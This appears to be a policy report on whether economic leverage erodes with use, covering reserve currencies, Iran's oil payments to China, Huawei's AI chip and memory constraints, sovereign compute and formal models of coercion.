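The dollar remains far ahead on the three usual measures. The yuan comes nowhere near China's 19 per cent share of the world economy.

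| Measure | Dollar | Euro | Yuan | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks' currency reserves | 57% | about 20% | about 2% | early 2026 | Fishman; García Herrero |
| Foreign exchange trading (shares add up to 200%) | 89% | about 29% | 8.5% | April 2025 | Chorzempa; Bank for International Settlements |
| Payments over Swift | 51% | 22% | under 3% | June 2026 | FXC Intelligence |

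The dollar's share of reserves has fallen by some 14 percentage points since 1999, when it was about 71 per cent. But its share of foreign exchange trading rose from 87 to 89 per cent between 2013 and 2025, so the yuan's gains there came from other currencies. The dollar's share of payments over Swift was also three percentage points higher in June 2026 than in July 2025, when it was 47.94 per cent, according to Trade Treasury Payments (2025).

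The reserve figures leave out gold. The European Central Bank's *The International Role of the Euro* (2025) included it at market prices and put the dollar at 46 per cent of official reserves at the end of 2024, gold at 20 per cent and the euro at 16 per cent. Rankings of the yuan also vary by source. China's central bank calls it the world's third payment currency, while Swift's *RMB Tracker* (2026) ranked it fifth in January 2026, and sixth when payments within the eurozone were excluded. The central bank may be including payments made outside Swift.

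World averages can hide what sanctioned countries do. The political scientist Daniel McDowell studied these countries in *Bucking the Buck* (2023), combining statistics on central banks' gold holdings with case studies of countries such as Russia and Turkey. He found that governments under American sanctions, or afraid of them, were more likely to adopt "anti-dollar policies", such as selling US government bonds or promoting other currencies in trade. These policies changed reserves more than payments. A central bank can sell its bonds on its own, but an exporter can stop using dollars only if its customers agree.

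Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell reached a similar result for reserves in *Gold as International Reserves* (2023). They identified 14 countries, all emerging economies, that had bought gold and raised its share of their reserves by at least 5 percentage points over two decades. Comparing countries over time, they found that gold's share tended to rise after financial sanctions by the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU or Japan. The rise seemed larger when these governments acted together, probably because the target then couldn't simply switch from dollars to euros.

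The European Central Bank's 2025 report examined the ten largest annual increases in gold's share of a country's reserves since 1999. Five were in countries that faced sanctions in the same year or the year before. This suggests that sanctions can prompt a large shift, but these extreme cases are little guide to how a typical sanctioned country behaves.

Political distance from the United States seems to matter even without sanctions, though the evidence is less direct. In *Mars or Mercury?* (2019), Eichengreen, Arnaud Mehl and Livia Chiţu examined the reserves of 19 countries before the First World War. A military alliance with a currency's issuer raised that currency's share of the ally's reserves by almost 30 percentage points. But this estimate comes from a period when several reserve currencies competed and switching between them was easier than it is today.

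Recent changes are much smaller. Gita Gopinath, then the second-ranking official at the IMF, reported in 2024 that among countries leaning towards China, the yuan's share of trade finance payments had roughly doubled since early 2022, from about 4 to 8 per cent, while the dollar's share had fallen. *Patterns of Invoicing Currency in Global Trade in a Fragmenting World Economy* (Emine Boz and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from 132 countries up to 2023, found that the dollar and the euro remained dominant in trade invoicing, while the yuan's use had grown from a low level.

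Even the freezing of Russia's reserves didn't drive payments out of the dollar. Fishman notes that in the three years afterwards the dollar gained share from the euro, the pound and the yen. Those currencies were no safer than the dollar from another freeze, because their governments had joined in this one.

### How Iran sells its oil

A sanctioned country needs only enough partners to buy its exports, even if the rest of the world keeps using the dollar. Iran found such partners among China's smaller banks and refiners. Bank of Kunlun handled oil payments for Iran until the US Treasury cut it off from the American financial system in 2012. After that, the bank had few dollar dealings left to lose, which made it more useful to Iran. The refiners are mostly independent companies in Shandong province, known as teapots, which sell their fuel inside China and can manage without American banks.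 China's large state oil companies, which operate worldwide, have mostly avoided Iranian oil.

The trade also relies on disguising the oil's origin. Tankers transfer Iranian crude to other ships at sea, and it often enters China labelled as Malaysian. The payments count as exit if they are in yuan and pass only through banks that the United States can't threaten. If a front company turns the proceeds into dollars, it is evading sanctions, and an American bank may still catch the payment.

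China bought about 1.38 million barrels a day of Iranian oil in 2025, according to the shipping data company Kpler, more than 80 per cent of what Iran shipped. At an assumed $60 a barrel, that is about $30 billion a year. 经济日报 puts all cross-border payments in 2025 at $208 trillion, so Iran's oil sales to China were equal to about 0.015 per cent of the world total. Moving all of these sales out of the dollar would barely change global payment statistics, even though they are the main source of Iran's export income.

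The United States can raise the cost of this shelter. It began sanctioning individual teapot refiners in March 2025, and some of them had trouble buying other crude and selling their products. By the end of that year, traders reported that Iranian oil was selling at roughly $8 to $10 a barrel below the international benchmark. Over a year, an $8 discount would cost Iran about $4 billion.

Iran also has trouble spending what it earns. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2025 that a Chinese buyer of Iranian oil had been paying into a little-known financial company, which used the money to pay Chinese contractors for construction projects in Iran. As much as $8.4 billion passed through this arrangement in 2024. Such payments are nearly impossible to block through banks in New York, but they leave Iran with airports and railways instead of money it can spend elsewhere. They also leave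 it dependent on one customer, which knows that Iran has few other buyers.

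## Alternatives to American chips and cloud services

Chinese companies can now make AI chips without Nvidia or TSMC, but the chips they make in 2026 will probably provide only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. A shortage of advanced memory limits their output most. Countries that the United States has not targeted are mostly building their own data centres around American chips. This protects them if a cloud provider closes their account, but not if Washington blocks chip exports.

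### Counting chips and counting computing power

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production will rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million.

But each Huawei chip does much less than an Nvidia chip. The strongest version of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit operations, which developers can use to run models. Huawei's output for 2026 has the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

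Huawei is closer to Nvidia on memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a model. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. The 950DT reads its memory half as fast as the B300, so at those prices both chips provide the same memory speed per dollar. The B300 still provides 3.4 times as much raw computing per dollar.

Other Chinese makers add only slightly to the total. Alibaba's chief executive called its Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), and Cambricon and MetaX also sell AI chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic production at about 80 per cent, which implies a national total of 1.1 million H100-equivalents (880,000 ÷ 0.8).

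Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market is a poor guide to whether they can replace American suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports an analysts' forecast, but Chinese makers could reach 90 per cent without producing more chips if Nvidia stopped selling to China.

Production plans need similar care. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies (single pieces of silicon) in 2026. That would be enough for at most 800,000 of Huawei's main AI chips, which contain two processor dies each. Epoch AI's later estimate is almost twice as high.

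In September 2026 Huawei announced that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A chip can be ready before it is in mass production. Nvidia is also improving its chips, and Epoch AI expects its advantage per chip to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027.

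### Factories and lithography

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to work without EUV lithography machines, so it uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to print finer patterns, which is slower and riskier. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

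SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar technology, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Yield, the share of chips that work, falls quickly as chips get larger, because a large chip is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, a 665-square-millimetre die, the size in Huawei's 2025 chip, would have a yield of about 18 per cent (0.7 raised to the power 665 ÷ 137), and the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950 would have a yield of about 35 per cent. This probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller once it relied mainly on SMIC.

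Much of Huawei's earlier output relied on foreign components. In 2024 it used a shell company to buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC, and a teardown of its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found TSMC processors and South Korean memory. SMIC has since expanded. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Ascend production would need at most 20,000. If that forecast was right, factory capacity no longer limits Ascend production.

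Lithography will limit how good Chinese chips can become. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to make them by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI expects SMIC to have nothing better than a 5-nanometre-class process before the end of the decade.

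### Why memory is the bottleneck

Huawei's most important shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought more than 10 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that few of the chips Huawei produces depend on Chinese HBM.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
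| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-stacked memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese HBM therefore supports only 16 per cent of the chips, and that figure may be too high. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to launch a recent type of HBM in the first half of 2026 but had not yet placed orders for mass production. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

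Huawei announced in September 2025 that its 950PR chip would use the company's own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Epoch AI infers from a picture and the specifications that the chip instead uses memory closer to the kind in phones.

The slower memory makes half of Huawei's chips less useful than a chip count would suggest. A model first processes the user's question, which mostly takes computing power. It then writes the answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and reads its weights from memory for each token. If each token requires reading 40 gigabytes, the 950PR, which reads 1,600 gigabytes a second, could produce at most 40 tokens a second for one user. The limit would be 100 for the 950DT and 200 for a B300. Serving many users together produces more tokens each time the weights are read, but the 950PR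 is still best suited to processing questions.

More memory alone will not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia would therefore produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory should shrink to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, so it would still produce about 100 times as much. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

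### How Beijing steers demand

The Chinese government pays for new supply and tries to guarantee buyers for it. Hefei's city government put up 80 per cent of the first 18 billion yuan invested in the memory chipmaker CXMT and supported it through years of losses, according to Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips*. CXMT has since gone public. Ang (2026), in *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready*, reports that experts disagree about whether the rise in its share price reflects a temporary memory shortage or a lasting change in the industry.

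Liang and Li observe in *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* that memory makers' expansion also gives Chinese toolmakers a chance to win orders. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese suppliers.

Data centres face similar pressure. In November 2025 Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones. The Financial Times reported that several provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips, which need more power for the same work.

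Beijing has also limited imports of Nvidia chips that Washington permits. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the stockpile has more than two-thirds of the processing power of Huawei's output for the year.

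That number comes from two unnamed people and looks high compared with Nvidia's reported sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would buy about 80,000 H200s, so most of the stockpile would have to come from other quarters or other sellers.

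Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. By late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also placed orders worth over $35 billion for more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that needs no special permission.

### Why refuse a rival's chips

Refusing American chips hurts the domestic companies that want them, but accepting them can prolong dependence. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) argues that the American chips permitted for sale to China are weaker than Nvidia's best but still better than Chinese ones, so they keep Chinese developers on American software and delay an independent Chinese system. Camba adds that the revenue helps pay for the next generation of American chips. Some American officials favour the sales for much the same reasons.

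The supply can also stop. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts, although the US government had approved the sales. A Chinese company that had planned its data centres around the H200 would have had to change its plans.

Refusing imported chips can give a country more compute only if it makes domestic production grow faster. Suppose a country's factories produce 20 units of compute in the first year. If the country also imports 50 units a year, domestic output grows by 30 per cent annually. If it imports nothing, guaranteed sales raise that growth to 60 per cent. Without imports, the country gets 20 units in the first year instead of 70. It doesn't get more new compute than it would have with imports until the fifth year, when it adds 131 units instead of 107, and its cumulative total doesn't catch up until the seventh.

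In 2026, however, memory supply limits Huawei's output more than demand does, so keeping out H200s can't make Huawei produce many more chips. Keeping them out can still push developers to write software for Chinese chips and assure manufacturers of future demand. Beijing's reported compromise fits this reasoning. AsiaOne's story cites a July report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running models.

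### Doing more with fewer or weaker chips

Chinese developers have also reduced how much compute they need. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token, so a conventional model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would take about 18 times as much compute to train on the same text, though it would probably also perform better.

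Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes such savings as evidence that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. This argument is convincing if the aim is to keep China from reaching a fixed level of ability, but weaker if the aim is to stay ahead, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies can use them too. If a new method triples what every chip can do, a country with 2 million chips then has the equivalent of 6 million, and a rival with 14 million has the equivalent of 42 million, which is still seven times as much.

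Huawei's other approach is to connect more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 of them, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72. On paper, one SuperPoD matches about 4,100 H100s. But its chips exchange data fastest with their neighbours, because traffic between distant chips shares links and may be delayed. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows real work.

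Larger clusters also don't increase the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates 320,000 Ascend 950DTs for 2026, enough for 39 SuperPoDs, which together would match about 160,000 H100s.

How much of this power developers can use depends on software. Huawei's CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The Ascend 950 supports a style of programming closer to CUDA's, which should make existing programs easier to adapt. Leading Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can, but Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve quickly if they used it heavily, because they would expose its faults.

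Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a substitute for access to an American company's model. For example, China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. Ten H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, would be just enough to hold the weights, and serving many users would take more. Running such a model therefore still requires chips, though far fewer than training it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American infrastructure helps these models spread. A customer who stops using American models may therefore still depend on American chips.

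### The remaining gap in models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Huawei's chips are to Nvidia's, though estimates of the gap between the models vary. Stanford researchers concluded in 2026 that China appeared to have "nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds a lag of several months or more. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and developers restrict the use of distillation to copy their models.

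The gap looks larger on difficult tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how British and American government testers compared Kimi K3's hacking abilities with those of the leading American models in July 2026. One test used 41 recent flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary user would find less difference.

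Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips that they bought, smuggled or rented, so none of this shows that Chinese chips can support leading models. Tencent's president said the November 2026 rule on rented compute would probably delay training of the company's next models. Such a delay would be surprising if enough Chinese chips were available to replace the rented ones.

The development of alternatives to American chips and cloud services depends on investment as well as export controls. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

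The compute gap depends at first on enforcement and later on how fast Chinese chip production grows. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that strict controls on smuggling, rental and H200 sales would double the American advantage in 2027, from 6 to 12 times. By 2030 the advantage would be 17 times if Chinese production grew slowly, but only 5 times if it grew quickly.

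### Sovereign compute outside China

Governments elsewhere are paying for sovereign compute, meaning data centres under national control, but most of these run on American chips. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in September 2025, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU has proposed a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, although no European company makes comparable chips in large numbers. India's national programme offered subsidised use of more than 38,000 chips by late 2025, but its suppliers, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, are all American.

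Even countries with strong chip industries buy from Nvidia. South Korea's companies dominate HBM, yet in October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply the country's government and businesses with more than 260,000 chips.

The Gulf states have money and energy but need Washington's permission to buy American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, if they met security and reporting conditions. G42 is building a large campus in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate its first major data centre. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Huawei equipment, around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company.

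Some cloud services sold as sovereign still leave customers dependent on American companies. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, for example, has European staff and German subsidiaries, but Amazon owns the subsidiaries. A 2018 American law lets US authorities demand data from American providers wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not rule out handing over French data without French approval.

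Such programmes may end a customer's dependence on American suppliers, insure it against a cut-off, or only give it a new provider or location while a foreign government can still cut it off. Which of these a programme achieves depends on what would keep working after a cut-off.

| Arrangement | If the American provider closes the account | If the United States stops chip exports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
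| American cloud company with a data centre in Europe | Service stops | Existing chips keep working | Change of landlord |
| Gulf data centre run by American companies | Their services stop, though the building and perhaps the chips remain | Existing chips keep working | Mostly a change of landlord |
| Nationally owned Nvidia chips with an open-weight model | No direct effect | Existing chips keep working, without replacements | Insurance |
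| Huawei chips with a Chinese open-weight model | No direct effect | No direct effect | Exit from American control, dependence on China |

*Sovereign by necessity?* reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends that smaller countries keep domestic control over running models and use open-weight models as a hedge, but it considers training at the leaders' pace out of reach for most. The cost of a leading model grows 2 to 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a programme that could match the leaders for $1 billion today would need $8 billion to $43 billion for a single model three years from now.

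Owning chips and keeping a downloaded model as insurance is cheaper, and it would have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic's newest models went offline. A ministry with both could have continued its work, though perhaps less well. It would not have needed new chips for years, as long as demand stayed about the same.

Switching to Huawei's chips is difficult even for a government willing to depend on China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Later that month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, then withdrew the statement within about a day. Huawei also has few chips to spare, since it can't yet make enough for China.

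## Whether leverage wears out with use

In March 2016 the US Treasury Secretary, Jacob Lew, warned that overusing sanctions could drive business away from the dollar. Lew's department had spent a decade making those sanctions stronger, so the warning was hardly an outsider's complaint. It is a version of the erosion argument. Erosion means the decline of leverage as targets and bystanders reduce their dependence on a hub, and the argument is that use brings it about:

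1. When a government cuts someone off from a hub, other users see a greater chance that it will cut them off too.
2. That makes an alternative worth its cost to more of them.
3. The alternative improves as more users join it.
4. The hub's controller can therefore do less harm the next time.

### When leaving pays

An example with invented numbers shows how a country might decide whether to build an alternative to a hub. Suppose the hub is worth 100 a year to the country and the alternative would be worth 80. Building the alternative costs 300, or 30 a year at 10 per cent interest. If the hub's controller cuts the country off before it has an alternative, the country loses 400.

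If the country leaves, it gives up 20 a year in quality and pays 30 a year in interest, but it avoids an expected loss of 400 times the yearly risk of a cut-off. Leaving is worthwhile if that risk is above 50/400, or 12.5 per cent.

Once the country has built the alternative, it has already spent the 300, so only the 20 in quality still counts. It will return only if the risk falls below 5 per cent (20 ÷ 400). If the controller lets the risk reach 13 per cent, lowering it to 10 will not bring the country back, although a steady 10 per cent would have kept it from leaving.

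If other countries join the alternative and raise its value to 90, the loss of quality shrinks to 10 and the threshold for leaving falls to 10 per cent (40 ÷ 400). A country that estimates its own risk at 11 per cent will now leave too, even though its opinion of the hub's controller hasn't changed.

The illustration simplifies a good deal. It assumes that the country knows the risk and cares only about its average loss, that the controller doesn't react, and that the alternative never wears out and is ready as soon as the country pays for it. That last assumption is far from true of chips. If the alternative took five years to build, its cost of 300 would grow with interest to 483 before anyone could use it, and the threshold would rise to about 17 per cent.

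Many governments use both the hub and an alternative, so the most misleading simplification is that the country has to choose between them. Suppose it keeps using the hub and holds the alternative as a backup, which reduces the loss from a cut-off from 400 to 100. Ignoring upkeep, the backup is worth building once the risk of a cut-off exceeds 10 per cent, because the expected saving (300 × risk) is then greater than the cost of 30. Leaving the hub becomes the better choice only when the risk reaches 20 per cent. With the backup in place, the harm that the controller can threaten has fallen by three-quarters, but traffic through the hub hasn't changed. The dollar's steady share of payments therefore can't show that American leverage is intact.

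### Whether one cut-off worries others

A cut-off worries bystanders only if they think it could happen to them. The freeze on Russia's reserves mattered more to governments that hoped to take a neighbour's territory than to those that didn't. The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave more governments reason to worry, because it applied to allies and came without published criteria. *Sovereign by necessity?* says that the theory of weaponized interdependence predicts the scramble for other suppliers that followed, and expects repeated coercion to speed up exit. Six months after the order, it is too early to tell how many of the resulting plans governments will pay for.

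Loosening controls can also make access look less secure. Chatham House notes that Washington scrapped the Diffusion Rule and relaxed its limits on the H200 while Congress was pushing to tighten them, which made planning difficult for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. When rules change this often, buyers learn that access depends on who is in office, even if the latest change favoured them.

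In *International Sanctions and Dollar Dominance*, Bianchi and Sosa-Padilla (2023) use a monetary model to show how expecting sanctions can lead investors to hold fewer dollar assets. It can also reduce the dollar's convenience yield, the interest that investors give up because dollar assets are easy to use and sell. In the model, these effects depend on the expectation of sanctions, and past sanctions are only one reason to expect new ones.

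*US Sanctions Reinforce the Dollar's Dominance* reaches the opposite conclusion. Foreign companies hesitate to build factories in a country that might confiscate them. If the country keeps its reserves in dollars, the United States can freeze them in retaliation, so the reserves act as collateral. The freeze on Russia's reserves showed that the United States was willing to do this, which gives risky countries more reason to hold dollars.

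The idea that reserves serve as collateral is ingenious, but the allies froze Russia's reserves because it invaded Ukraine, not because it confiscated foreign factories. A country that puts up this collateral can't choose which of its actions will lose it the money. Central banks have bought a lot of gold since 2022, which suggests that at least some of them worried more about losing reserves than about reassuring investors.

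### Whether the alternative is worth having

A worried government still needs an affordable alternative. A central bank can swap bonds for gold fairly cheaply, whereas replacing advanced chips takes years. According to Marciniak, the target usually suffers immediate harm, then stockpiles, finds substitutes and builds parallel systems. Leverage may therefore look strongest just after a government uses it, before the target has had time to respond.

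In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) describe using language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports for reactions to tariffs, sanctions and export controls. They found that Chinese companies responded to the American chip controls by increasing their research and development, while Western companies mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China.

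This method can detect threats that don't show up in trade statistics because the targets gave in. But a Chinese chipmaker has good reason to tell its investors and its government that it is investing in self-reliance. Spending more on research also doesn't mean that a company can produce a competitive chip.

Clayton and colleagues also credit Russia's preparations after 2014 with blunting the sanctions of 2022. These preparations included a domestic payment system and links to Chinese ones. They helped, but so did the allies' decision to leave energy payments open.

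Payment systems improve as more banks join them. Telecommunications equipment can also improve as more countries use it, and Clayton and colleagues describe how the United States used this effect against Huawei. It pressed European governments to stop using the company's 5G technology, and each country that rejected the technology made it less attractive to others, including some that the United States couldn't pressure directly. AI chips benefit less from having more users, mainly through better software and more manufacturing experience.

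The same effect protects the hub as long as few users have left, which may be one reason the dollar held up. On measures reported by the Atlantic Council, dollar dominance began rising in 2020 and stabilised despite the sanctions of 2022.

### A formal model of coercion and restraint

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), the same three economists model how a dominant country (the "hegemon") and its potential targets respond to each other. In the basic version, the hegemon controls a global financial service, and every other country has a home alternative that only its own banks use. Each service works better the more banks use it.

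Each government first taxes or subsidises its own banks' use of the two services. The hegemon then tells every foreign bank to meet its demands or lose access. It may demand money, changes in how the bank does business, or political concessions. The banks accept or refuse, then carry on their business.

A bank accepts the hegemon's demands if meeting them costs it no more than losing access would. If *V* is its profit with access, *V*° its profit without access, and *T* the cost of the demands, it accepts when *V* − *T* ≥ *V*°. The hegemon wants *T* as large as possible, so it sets *T* at *V* − *V*°, the most the bank will accept.

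Suppose a foreign bank would earn 100 with access to the hegemon's service and 60 without it. The hegemon can demand 40 for access. It could demand more if its service were better, which would raise the 100, or if the bank's home alternative were worse, which would lower the 60. It therefore encourages foreign banks to use its service, as a government acting for the whole world would, but it also discourages them from using their home alternatives. Foreign banks end up depending on the hegemon more than is best for the world.

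The bank keeps 60 after paying, the same as if it had refused. Its government knows this in advance, so it ignores the 100 and tries to raise the 60. Business that goes to the hegemon's service does not strengthen the home alternative, so in the basic model every government bans the hegemon's service outright, and the hegemon loses all its power. Every country, including the hegemon, ends up worse off than if coercion had been impossible.

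Clayton and colleagues consider complete separation an extreme result. Their more general version predicts only a tendency towards it, with each government protecting itself more than is good for the others. Governments rather than banks make these decisions because a single bank that gives in to an American demand ignores the effect on its country's payment system. In related work, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger similarly find that coercing companies has an advantage over coercing governments because a company weighs only its private costs.

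The model also shows how a hegemon can gain by limiting what it takes. Suppose it commits to taking no more than 20 per cent of the 100 a bank earns with access. The bank then keeps 80, more than the 60 it would earn at home, so its government has a reason to let it use the hegemon's service. The hegemon collects 20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that, in the basic model, committing to a small enough share always leaves the hegemon better off than making no commitment. They see bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly as ways of making such commitments believable.

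But the model assumes that the promise is credible. In the example, the hegemon could still take another 20 once the banks depended on it, and a government in a crisis might well do so.

Clayton and colleagues leave to later research both competition between hegemons and the time it takes to build alternatives. Both matter a great deal for chips, since China is a rival hegemon and a chip factory takes years to build. Governments in the model also foresee coercion from the start, so they don't learn to expect it from past cut-offs. The hegemon never has to cut anyone off, because it only makes demands that its targets will accept. The model therefore supports the claim that countries move away from a hub when they expect coercion, but it can't show that using the hub for coercion creates that expectation.

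### How fast leverage falls

Clayton and colleagues also calculate how a hegemon's power depends on its share of a market. If it withdraws its supplies, the cost of a country's whole bundle of foreign supplies rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) raised to the power 1 ÷ (*σ* − 1). Here *s* is the hegemon's share of those foreign supplies, and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. They set *σ* at 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods and other services. With those values, the formula gives these results:

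| Hegemon's share of foreign supply | Rise in cost, financial services | Rise in cost, goods and other services |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 370 times | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 47 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| 85% | 11 times | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 8 times | 1.4 times |

A country's total loss would be much smaller than the figures for finance suggest, because it spends little on foreign financial services and can partly replace them with domestic ones. The figures also depend heavily on *σ*, which is hard to estimate. If *σ* were 2.2, the cost of financial services would rise by a factor of 12 when the hegemon's share was 95 per cent and by a factor of 5 when it was 85 per cent. But the first few percentage points of share that a hegemon loses still reduce its power the most.

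The United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90 per cent of a country's foreign financial services. Clayton and colleagues therefore think American policymakers are wrong to take comfort in how small China's alternatives are. A Chinese system's growth from 1 to 10 per cent of the market would damage American power more than any later gain of the same size. This lends some support to Friedlander's argument in *The Limits of Great Power Economic Statecraft* (2026) that economic coercion by great powers has passed its peak and that middle powers will probably benefit.

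The result assumes, however, that a small alternative can take on new customers when the hub closes. China's payment system CIPS probably could, since it is limited mainly by demand for the yuan rather than by capacity, but Huawei could not, because it can't make enough chips even for China. A rival with 10 per cent of the market therefore reduces the hub's leverage much more in payments than in chips.

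### Galileo and China's earlier plans

Europe decided to build its own satellite navigation system although the United States had never cut it off from GPS. The project began with the European Commission's proposal *Galileo* (February 1999). CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reported that the Commission wanted to end the difficulties of depending on American and Russian satellites that Europe did not control. Commerce mattered too, and EUR-Lex's official summary, *Satellite navigation*, describes Galileo as an independent technology to compete with the American and Russian systems. CSIS judged in 2004 that the fundamental reason was political and, at some level, a distrust of the United States.

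The United States tried to talk Europe out of building Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. AFP's *US Warns EU About Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) reported that the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to EU defence ministers in December 2001 about the risks to future NATO operations. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported that the chairman of the US joint chiefs of staff made a similar argument in public, while President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up the project. American pressure may have helped Chirac's case by reminding Europeans that the United States controlled GPS.

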